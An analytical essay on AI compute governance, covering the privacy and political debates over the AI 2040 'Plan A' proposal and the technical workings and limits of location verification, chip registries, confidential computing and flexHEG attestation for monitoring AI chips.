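3. Secrets can stay secret. A check can reveal whether a developer kept the rules without exposing models, military work or people's conversations to anyone who could exploit them, including the developer's own government.
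4. Small users can be left alone. Dangerous AI keeps needing far more computing than ordinary people and small organisations have. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming chips are already nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them or limit what they can do.

Satisfying all four at once is hard. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous training, but it also gives governments many more clusters to find and subjects more people to monitoring. Inspecting chip activity more closely makes cheating harder but puts more secrets at risk.

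## Why some critics were not persuaded

Two exchanges, one in 2023 and one in July 2026, record how critics responded after supporters presented these proposals to them. The critics were individuals writing online, so the exchanges show their arguments but not how many people share them.

In the earlier exchange, under Mowshowitz's post, a commenter who worried about a surveillance state found the passage too breezy and thought it was written for people who already agreed. Mowshowitz had relied on Shavit's paper, and the commenter pointed out that Shavit had not claimed to have a working system, so nobody yet knew whether governments could monitor training without intruding on people's privacy.

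The commenter also expected that data-centre monitoring would fail if developers learned to train large models over the internet, and that governments would then monitor more invasively. According to Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the largest successful run of this kind by July 2026 had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it still used AI chips.

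The commenter's other points apply even if private monitoring works perfectly. A government would still have to choose it over a version that collects more, and the commenter saw little reason to expect that. The commenter also argued that supporters should count the harms of the system a government would actually install, rather than those of the ideal design, because the public would live under the installed system.

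The commenter also worried that if AI systems come to do most of the thinking that matters, access to them will be the most important resource on Earth, and a government that decides which systems may exist will control that access. None of the four premises behind the reply addresses this, because the government would still have that power even if a verifier kept every developer's and user's secrets. The commenter accepted that giving governments such machinery might be necessary to prevent something worse, but wanted supporters to admit how dangerous it was.

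### What Plan A would require

Most of these points came up again in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more detailed proposal. *AI 2040* describes year by year what the group thinks the United States and China should do about AI, a plan it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

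Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author. He sets out the main rules in his post on chip regulation and in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

- Chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them must register with the government and accept inspections. Owners need permission to resell chips.
- The two governments find 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can inspect.
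- Any data centre that trains models publishes basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and must be able to prove that it is running the code it claims to run.
- Either government can halt the chips at any time. Cryptographic software in the chips would eventually make this possible, and cruder kill switches would do until then.
- After 2030, companies may no longer train new open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and run. They must publish their research instead.

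*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast with Kokotajlo, explains that the plan would have each country regulate its own companies while the others checked, instead of creating a world regulator.

Outside researchers have fallen well short of finding 98.5% of the chips. Epoch AI could trace about 78% of frontier AI chips to an owner, though governments would also have Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records. Even if 98.5% were found, the missing 1.5% would amount to 240,000 of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government secretly training a military AI on its hidden share would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

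That calculation is one reason the plan has a deadline. Another is Matthew Barnett's worry that dangerous AI will need less and less compute. Alexander writes that stopping this trend entirely could require measures that look authoritarian, and that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement before they have to decide whether to take them.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

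Several people called these rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall similarly. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, accept inspections and prove that their premises are secure. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. Doctors and patients find the system extremely annoying, and it sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14 and most people outside the industry hardly notice the rules. Alexander thought chip factories would be easier to regulate than drug factories because they are fewer and belong to bigger companies.

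He distinguished the direct burden of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it. Banning cocaine stops people from using it, but enforcing the ban also led to no-knock raids, street searches and violent cartels. For AI chips, he expected the direct burden to be a price rise of perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. He saw no reason why enforcement should do more damage than it does in other industries. He guessed that making AI chips would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. This was a compromise between his own rough guess, from the 40th to the 75th, and that of a chip expert he consulted, from the 20th to the 95th.

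The comparison is convincing for factories and warehouses, but less so for what happens after the sale. The pharmacy database is an odd example to cite in defence of privacy because it records individual people's medicines. It also holds far less than a monitored data centre might. A pharmacy record shows that someone takes Xanax, but monitoring a chip could reveal what that person told a chatbot about their reasons for taking it.

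Alexander also argued that people already tolerate worse. Banks monitor ordinary purchases, and in January 2026 the Trump administration started requiring AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities and certify the physical security of their customers' customers. As far as he knew, nobody who attacked Plan A had objected. But those rules were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, so they were narrower than a register of nearly all AI chips. He also cited a debate among about a dozen OpenAI employees over whether to warn the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada. That example shows companies can read these conversations, but it is a weak reason to let governments read them too.

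Alexander conceded that Plan A would reduce freedom in three substantial ways. The chip industry would face much stricter regulation. Companies would stop training open-weight models, though he suspected that these might be too expensive to give away by then anyway. Governments might also have to tax consumer hardware for a while. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, so it suggests considering a limit if production headed towards twice its current level. Manufacturers could avoid the tax by redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, but some of Alexander's readers found this worse than the tax. One, who had built a home computer from old server parts, was especially afraid of hardware that restricts what its owner can run.

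Alexander was less optimistic than the plan about replacing open-weight models with open research. The plan predicts that any company with enough compute could use the published research to build a comparable AI, and that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Alexander warned that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and leave out the duty to publish. The 2023 commenter had made much the same prediction about private monitoring. Alexander still denied that the ban involved surveillance, because it would stop companies from training new models and nobody would search home computers for old ones.

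### What a government could read

A review on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is mostly about the information that passes through the chips, which Alexander's comparison leaves out. The reviewer liked parts of the plan, including its measures to help outsiders understand how companies train AI. But under Plan A, governments could tap optical cables and read the traffic from nearly all AI computing as plain text. The plan also predicts that almost the whole economy will run on AI, so anyone designing a product, running a business or planning an election campaign would do it on machines that a government could tap.

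Plan A includes a privacy rule called zero data retention, under which AI companies do not store what people ask. The reviewer thought its guarantees were limited. Worldwide, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers with full zero data retention, and only with fairly weak models. Up to 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic version of the rule, and up to 100 billion with no such protection.

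If the world reached all three limits, about one part in a million of its AI compute would have the full guarantee. The share of private conversations without the guarantee could be considerably smaller than the share of compute without it, because much of that compute might go to research or industry. The middle tier alone could be six times as large as all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, but the 100,000 H100-equivalents with the full guarantee would be less than 1% even of that 2025 total.

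The reviewer also complained that the plan does a lot to stop either country from leaving the agreement but little to make them keep to zero data retention. The reviewer expected that a government would drop the privacy rule and keep everything else, and wrote that the authors "have a hope, which is not a plan". Another commenter thought the problem applied to almost any plan, because the governments and companies carrying it out would always prefer a similar version that gave them more power. The commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A with zero data retention instead of Plan A without it.

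One of the plan's authors replied that every alternative except shutting AI development down completely would pose a greater surveillance risk. The author argued that under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have leading models, and the public would see more of how developers train them. A sympathetic commenter added that companies that couldn't compete by building more powerful models might compete on privacy, and that the US government could already, in theory, monitor conversations with most AI models. Someone else replied that the government currently has to ask a company for its records and give a reason, so direct access to the hardware would be a substantial escalation.

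The reviewer defended open-weight models on similar grounds. These models let a small company run AI on machines it controls, and let consumers choose a provider that takes privacy seriously. Strong encryption helps even people who never use it, because they can switch to it if they need to, and because its ordinary users make it harder for a government to treat every user as a suspect. The reviewer thought private AI services might offer the same benefits.

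Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, was more concerned with state power in general. He argued that network taps and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute would give governments the means for deep repression, and that Plan A's verification was designed to catch countries breaking the agreement but did little to prevent governments from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accused him of misrepresentation. It said that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. It argued that the taps would spread power by letting the public and other governments see what the US government can see now.

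This is a reasonable answer to the fear that one government will secretly control AI, but it does much less for private conversations. It was a defense of public access to the code that trains AI models, while the LessWrong review was about people using the finished models. Officials could still read users' chats even if all the training code were public.

### Who decides, and who gains

Some critics accepted that the monitoring might work but doubted the politics. The LessWrong reviewer complained that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

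The reviewer argued that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way, and gave the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as an example. Under Plan A, if the phone call failed, each country's main remaining option would be to destroy the other's AI compute. Few governments would want to agree to that without knowing what steps would come before it. Better verification would not help much, because both governments could agree on every fact about the Chinese company and still disagree about whether its work was dangerous.

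The facts will not always be clear either. Another critic pointed out that somebody has to decide whether a gap in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and whether a company has made a sound argument that its AI is safe. In many of the plan's own hypothetical failures, the monitoring works but the people in charge explain the warning away.

Dave Friedman makes both kinds of objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan's supporters call its verification "trustless" because neither side has to rely on the other's good faith. Friedman replies that each side would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules of evidence, and believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. By the project's own assessment, much of the necessary work has not started or is behind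 schedule, yet in the scenario the two countries go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

Friedman's larger point is that verification cannot settle who gains from an agreement. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which might appeal to Beijing but would be hard for Washington to accept. If the agreement preserved a large American lead instead, China would probably see it as a way to hold the country back. Knowing where every chip is would not make either version acceptable to both governments. Friedman reports that the authors themselves individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

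Friedman would start much smaller, with narrow obligations, inspections limited to declared civilian data centres, concessions that either side could reverse, and third parties to settle disputes. Inspectors would see fewer places, which would ease some privacy worries but leave more computing unchecked.

Mowshowitz, who wrote the 2023 reply, accepted part of the political criticism in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). One argument was that China would refuse any agreement that kept it behind, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He agreed that finding terms both could accept would be difficult at best, but noted that many agreements look impossible until the need becomes urgent.

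### Who gave ground

Nobody in these exchanges announced a change of mind about Plan A as a whole, but several people conceded parts of the argument.

One Plan A author made the most significant concession in a reply to the LessWrong review. This author thought the plan would still work fairly well without the open-weight ban and with zero data retention for a much larger share of AI use, and asked whether those changes would satisfy the reviewer. Another commenter objected that, without the ban, terrorists would use open-weight models to engineer pandemics. The author replied that they probably would eventually, but that defences built in the early 2030s might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The author also accepted that the United States and China could begin with Plan A and then move to a more authoritarian version, but thought this seemed to be an argument against the other plans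 too. These were quick replies in a comment thread, so they show what one author might give up more than what the project has decided.

Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now. In the discussion of the response to Krier, a defender of the plan agreed that this was "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects such involvement to go badly.

The reviewer gave some ground as well. The reviewer had doubted that China would want an agreement, partly because China might not fall behind, but accepted the plan's author's reply that the United States would have more reason to want one if China caught up. The reviewer also thought that, even without Plan A, people would probably lose the ability to run advanced open-weight models on their own machines at some point during very rapid AI progress, but saw no reason to stop fighting for those models. The sympathetic commenter agreed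 that losing the models would be a real loss for privacy. By the end, their main complaint was that the review had made Plan A sound uniquely bad, when governments were likely to ban the models anyway.

The writer Ramez Naam acknowledged that Plan A was meant to prevent authoritarianism, but thought its proposals violated at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He said he would reconsider if he saw evidence that AI could improve very rapidly, that people could lose control of it, and that it might plausibly act against them. Mowshowitz doubted that any evidence would satisfy Naam. He thought it unreasonable to compare limits on compute to the worst governments in history, and pointed out that free countries had imposed harsher restrictions during the Covid pandemic. But he did not endorse Plan A, and said it would be a very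 large mistake if superintelligence was not coming before 2050.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought this was the main disagreement. He would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its supporters if confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, but he had no idea which was true. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. People who expected no such disasters could accept this because they would not expect to have to act on it. Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory, but asked who would make the agreement and whether anyone would honour it, since people had already crossed many supposed red lines in AI with little hesitation.

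## Can AI chips be located without tracking people?

An AI chip in a data centre usually stays in the same rack for years and belongs to a company, so its location reveals far less about any individual than a phone's does. Mowshowitz suggested tracking chips with smartphone technology, but this relies heavily on satellite signals, which are weak indoors and which a chip's owner could imitate with a transmitter. Researchers now tend to prefer estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found this method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake.

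### How a chip proves where it is

The method is a form of attestation. It needs a chip with a private key, and a server at a known place that the verifier trusts, which researchers call a landmark. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
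3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks that the signature is genuine.
4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step is to convert the delay into a maximum distance. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the distance is at most the signal's speed multiplied by half the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the landmark. In optical fibre, light covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, so the same delay would put the chip within 100 km. The 150 km limit is safer because the chip's owner could use a radio link, which sends signals through the air at almost the speed of light.

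The result is always a maximum distance, because signals can be delayed but cannot travel faster than light. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to relay messages. That computer cannot sign the number itself, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light, the round trip would take 17 milliseconds. If several landmarks challenge the same chip, each response places it within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

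### Why the location is only approximate

Real signals take longer than the calculation allows for because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. The verifier can subtract the signing time, but only if it is sure the chip could not have signed faster. Each unexplained millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the radius of the circle.

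How much this matters depends on geography. A ten-millisecond round trip from a landmark in Singapore places a chip within 1,500 km, which rules out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a one-millisecond round trip would leave some doubt. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors, reports a median error of under 100 km, with accuracy depending on how many landmarks are nearby.

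An owner can deliberately slow a chip's answers. This makes the circle larger, so the verifier learns less, but it cannot make a distant chip look close. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that an unusual delay can be a warning sign. A regulator could then ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector.

A stolen key is a much worse problem. Anyone who copies a chip's private key can put it on a cheap computer next to the landmark, and that computer will sign every challenge almost immediately while the real chip works thousands of kilometres away. The landmark would then correctly measure the distance to that computer instead of the chip.

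If every chip has its own key, a smuggler needs the key to each chip whose location they want to fake. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report of a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Faking the location of that shipment would have meant stealing more than 8,000 keys one by one, unless a design flaw exposed the key in every chip of the same model or someone copied the keys at the factory. Most smugglers probably could not exploit such a flaw or get the keys from the factory, but a government might.

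IAPS thought a software-only version would be feasible in the near future and estimated that it would cost under $1 million to set up. That makes it attractive for catching smugglers. However, software cannot improve the physical protection of the key in a chip already in use, so the cheapest version would also be the easiest for a hostile government to defeat.

### What the verifier learns

The main alternatives are to ask owners where their chips are, to keep a central registry, or to send inspectors to look at a sample.

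| Method | What it reveals about the owner | What it reveals about the work | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported location | Whatever the owner declares | Nothing | Give a false address |
| Chip registry | Name, sites and number of chips | Nothing directly, though the size of a site limits what it can train | Resell chips without reporting it |
| Timed challenge | Rough area, and when the chip is online | Nothing | Steal the key |
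| Physical spot check | Exact site, layout and security | Perhaps a little, from the equipment on view | Move or borrow chips before a visit |

A timed challenge reveals almost nothing about the work a chip is doing, because the chip sends back only a signature. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for using such checks in export control, makes the same point about models, data and computations. The server can still detect when the chip is switched on and connected. Hourly challenges would also reveal when a new cluster starts up, which might matter to an army even if most companies would not mind.

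An export regulator only needs confirmation that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, so it may not need to know the exact location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check that keeps that location hidden.

But a timed challenge is of limited use without a registry. An answer can show, for example, that the chip with a certain key is near Singapore, but only a registry can show who should have that chip and whether it should be there. A registry is also needed to detect that another chip has stopped answering. Both papers on location verification recommend combining the two. The registry then holds most of the sensitive information, because it links the chips to named owners and particular buildings.

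Spot checks can test whether the registry is accurate without examining every chip. If an owner has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 100, inspectors who ask to see 100 chips picked at random from the registry have about a 63% chance of finding at least one missing. Checking 300 raises the chance to about 95%. This works only if the owner cannot bring sold chips back for the visit or show the inspectors dummy equipment. Inspectors could guard against dummies by having each chip sign a cryptographic challenge in front of them.

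Locating AI chips does not require tracking people, as long as the rules apply only to data-centre chips. If they also covered the graphics cards in home computers, the chip registry would become a list of private individuals and their addresses. The cryptography would be the same in both cases, so the public's privacy depends on the decision to exempt small owners.

### The 2026 assessment

The most detailed comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explained its findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The report covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management software, and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and timed challenges, which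 it calls ping-based location verification.

CSET assessed whether each method for locating chips was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed challenges met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that the US government initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

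The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method should detect and at what cost. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed challenges. This comparison measures only relative value, so timed challenges could still miss most smuggled chips. Feldgoise said that timed challenges have serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter. CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

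One limitation of location verification is its accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough for export controls, which mostly depend on what country a chip is in, but not for an agreement like MIRI's draft, which depends on keeping chips in declared facilities. A circle of that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres, so a government could move its chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one across the city without the location checks detecting it.

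A landmark inside the data centre could in principle locate a chip much more precisely, because a round trip of one microsecond would put the chip within 150 metres. But an uncertainty of even ten microseconds in the chip's signing time would add 1.5 km to that distance. Chips would need to sign at a very predictable speed, and somebody would have to make sure that the owner did not move the landmark together with the chips. Timed challenges could therefore help inspectors verifying an AI agreement decide where to go, but could not replace them.

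### The test case: US export controls

Many advanced AI chips have reached China despite US export controls. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of China's AI compute.

Smuggling is fairly easy because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls for the US Commerce Department, has little idea where chips go after that. Tim Fist of the think tank IFP told Reuters in May 2025 that knowing just which country a chip is in would let the bureau separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those worth investigating.

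The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is meant to provide that information. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism does not have to be a timed challenge. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, also accepts periodic audits at the customer's site, other methods the department approves, and, in an option close to self-reporting, periodic certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips.

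In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, criticises the word "periodic". If owners know when auditors are coming, they can move the evidence first, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. This objection to the audits is sound, but it applies less to timed challenges, which a server can send at any moment.

The bill is not yet law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (July 2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

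### What the industry said it could do

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to blanket mandates for mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also warned that rushing to require costly and unproven features could damage trust in American chips (SIA, 2026).

It was fair to call the method "untested" if that meant nobody had tried it on a large scale against smugglers, but "infeasible" was harder to defend. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers had already demonstrated delay-based location on Nvidia H100s, and AI Frontiers says manufacturers could add it with a firmware update.

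Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia told him much the same in private. In an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said that the company's representatives never put anything in writing, but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". This is a single account from someone promoting the bill, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

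Better evidence soon came from Nvidia, which announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly to let customers monitor how their chips were performing. The company confirmed at the time that the tool could also show which country a chip was in. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the tool could prevent smuggling, Nvidia avoided the question and said the amount of smuggling was insignificant. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate.

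On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia says that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites in person. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date.

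The announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least at the country level, but it does not show that the checks catch smugglers. The 100,000 chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted, and customers installed the tool voluntarily, which smugglers probably would not do.

Fleet Intelligence may also collect more than a timed challenge would. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines communication delays with telemetry, the technical data servers report about themselves. Performance data can indicate how hard a chip is working, so the tool is less private than a simple signature, though far less intrusive than reading anyone's conversations.

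### From where to who

The US government wanted to know more than where chips were. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. It gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers in the region or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

US officials have begun to ask who is using AI chips, as well as where the chips are. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. A data centre outside the United States now needs a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, roughly 760 H100s. An amendment offered in June for the House defence bill would have the government look for mechanisms that show whether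 anyone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip (Huizenga, 2026).

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia declined to comment. It has commercial reasons to want such lists, since demand for its chips exceeds supply, but a customer list reveals much more than a chip's rough position.

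Even very private location checks may not settle the police-state objection, because a government that cannot learn what it wants from them will look for other information. So far, the additional demands concern companies that rent large amounts of computing power. Foster wants to go further with a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence to operate.

### Why a rival would not accept this

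American export controls are a rather one-sided test of location checks. The United States makes the rules, an American company supplies the chips and the tool, and the results go to an American agency. Nvidia's new requirement does not apply to American neoclouds, and the draft bill would let American companies vouch for chips they control. China would learn nothing from these measures about chips in the United States.

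China already distrusts Nvidia. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned the company over claims that its chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). A tracking tool that Nvidia requires and US officials audit is unlikely to reassure that regulator. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether chips with built-in controls would keep the world's trust even without a treaty.

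The technical problem is that whoever makes the keys can fake the answers. If Nvidia kept copies of the keys, it could make American chips appear to be anywhere. The United States would have the same worry about chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese manufacturer. A government that controls a landmark server can also distort the results by changing the server's clock or lying about where the server is.

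An agreement could deal with much of this. Both sides could watch the factories install the keys, and each could run its own landmarks on the other's territory. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk given before the current dispute, Foster (2025) combined location checks with international cooperation on licensing AI chips. The current requirements would give engineers practice with the measurements but do little else to prepare for such a system. China and the United States would still need permission to put servers near each other's data centres, and both would need some other way to find chips that never respond.

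## Can chips show how they are used without exposing the work?

A location check can show that 10,000 chips are in a declared data centre, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. To tell which, a verifier needs evidence about the computing itself, which could come from security features inside the chip, a separate device beside it, or measurements on the cables outside. Evidence from inside the chip is the most detailed but requires the most trust in the chip's maker.

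### Security features inside the chip

Nvidia's recent AI chips come with confidential computing. Its attestation rests on a chain of trust that begins in the factory:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a private key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, and refuses to load firmware without one. Engineers call this secure boot.
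3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints.
5. The verifier confirms that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, then compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expected.

The server's main processor produces a similar report. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system that combines the two, calls the expected fingerprints "golden" measurements. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips release the keys for a session only after these checks succeed. The hardware then protects the prompts, answers and model weights from the machine's operator.

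This kind of secrecy suits a customer who rents a machine and does not trust its owner. In a treaty, the prover may well own the machine, and it wants to keep its work secret from the verifier. The report's contents determine whether it can. A program's fingerprint reveals nothing about the program, but a verifier can't use it without knowing which program it belongs to.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two ways to deal with this in *Part II*, the technical volume of their flexHEG reports. The developer could give auditors a full log of its software and data, and the signatures would show the log was genuine, but the auditors would then see the work. Alternatively, both sides could agree on a checking program that examines the work inside the sealed area and signs a statement that the work passed. The verifier would need to understand only the checking program. Nobody has yet written one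 that can reliably check a large training run.

An attested report also covers only the program that produced it. The owner could run approved software, collect the signed report, and then turn attestation off to train a different model. Baker and colleagues suggest a form of secure boot that the owner cannot disable, so that the chip would record every job.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential computing slows inference by less than 7% on a model with 8 billion weights and hardly at all on one with 70 billion. Scale has been a bigger obstacle than speed. In April 2026, Ansari judged the technology suitable for checking single chips but not whole training runs, because it did not yet cover several AI chips working together. The Blackwell benchmark, from August, describes a system that also encrypts the links between chips. That removes part of the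 obstacle, but a leading training run uses thousands of chips in many servers.

As with location checks, a rival state would distrust the manufacturer because a company that kept copies of the keys could fake the reports. The manufacturer could also leave a deliberate flaw in the design for its own government to use. Baker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers disclose their designs and let the other side scan chips to see if they match, but they list the matching as an unsolved research problem.

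Honest mistakes would also cause trouble. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related features from Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but a flaw in the hardware usually lasts as long as the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

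### When the prover owns the building

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken the protections of several commercial secure processors, sometimes extracting the keys that make attestation reports believable. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of confidential computing, cites two such attacks from one 2026 conference. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reviews others and presents a software-only attack on an older AMD processor.

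A cloud customer can often accept this risk, since a cloud company that opened its own servers to spy on customers would need to keep its staff quiet and would lose its business if they talked. A government cheating on a treaty is in a much stronger position because it controls the building and the guards, can take months over the work, and can practise on identical chips bought elsewhere. With a stolen key, it could sign false reports as easily as it could fake a chip's location.

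Petrie and Aarne, like Harack, would not rely on attested software against a sophisticated state, but they think it may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. If so, regulators could oversee AI companies without reading their code. Under a treaty, a verifier could trust attestation only as far as it had evidence that nobody had opened the machines.

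The verifier could get that evidence from tamper-evident seals, cameras and random spot checks like those that can test a chip registry. If a government had opened a tenth of its machines, checking 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, as long as the damage was visible. The system was supposed to replace inspectors but would still need some, although they would examine casings and seals instead of code or conversations.

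### A second device beside the chip

A flexHEG does the checking outside the AI chip, in a guarantee processor. This small computer reads what the AI chip is doing, tests it against agreed rules and signs the result. A secure enclosure around the hardware reveals tampering or reacts to it. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster. The AI chip's maker does not have to supply that card, and a guarantee processor is simple enough that its designers could publish everything about it. States could also install guarantee processors from three manufacturers and accept the result that at least two of the processors give.

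Suppose that the rule is a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on any training run. In a design that Petrie and Aarne sketch, the check would work as follows:

1. The operator turns every AI chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor starts a new log with its own count at zero.
2. Training data enters through the device, which records its fingerprint and size.
3. While the AI chip works, the device counts the operations.
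4. Whenever the chip sends results to another chip, the device attaches its log. The receiving device adds any chips that are missing from its own log, and keeps the higher count where both logs have an entry.
5. At the end, the device adds up the entries, compares the total with the cap and signs a statement that the run was within it or was not.

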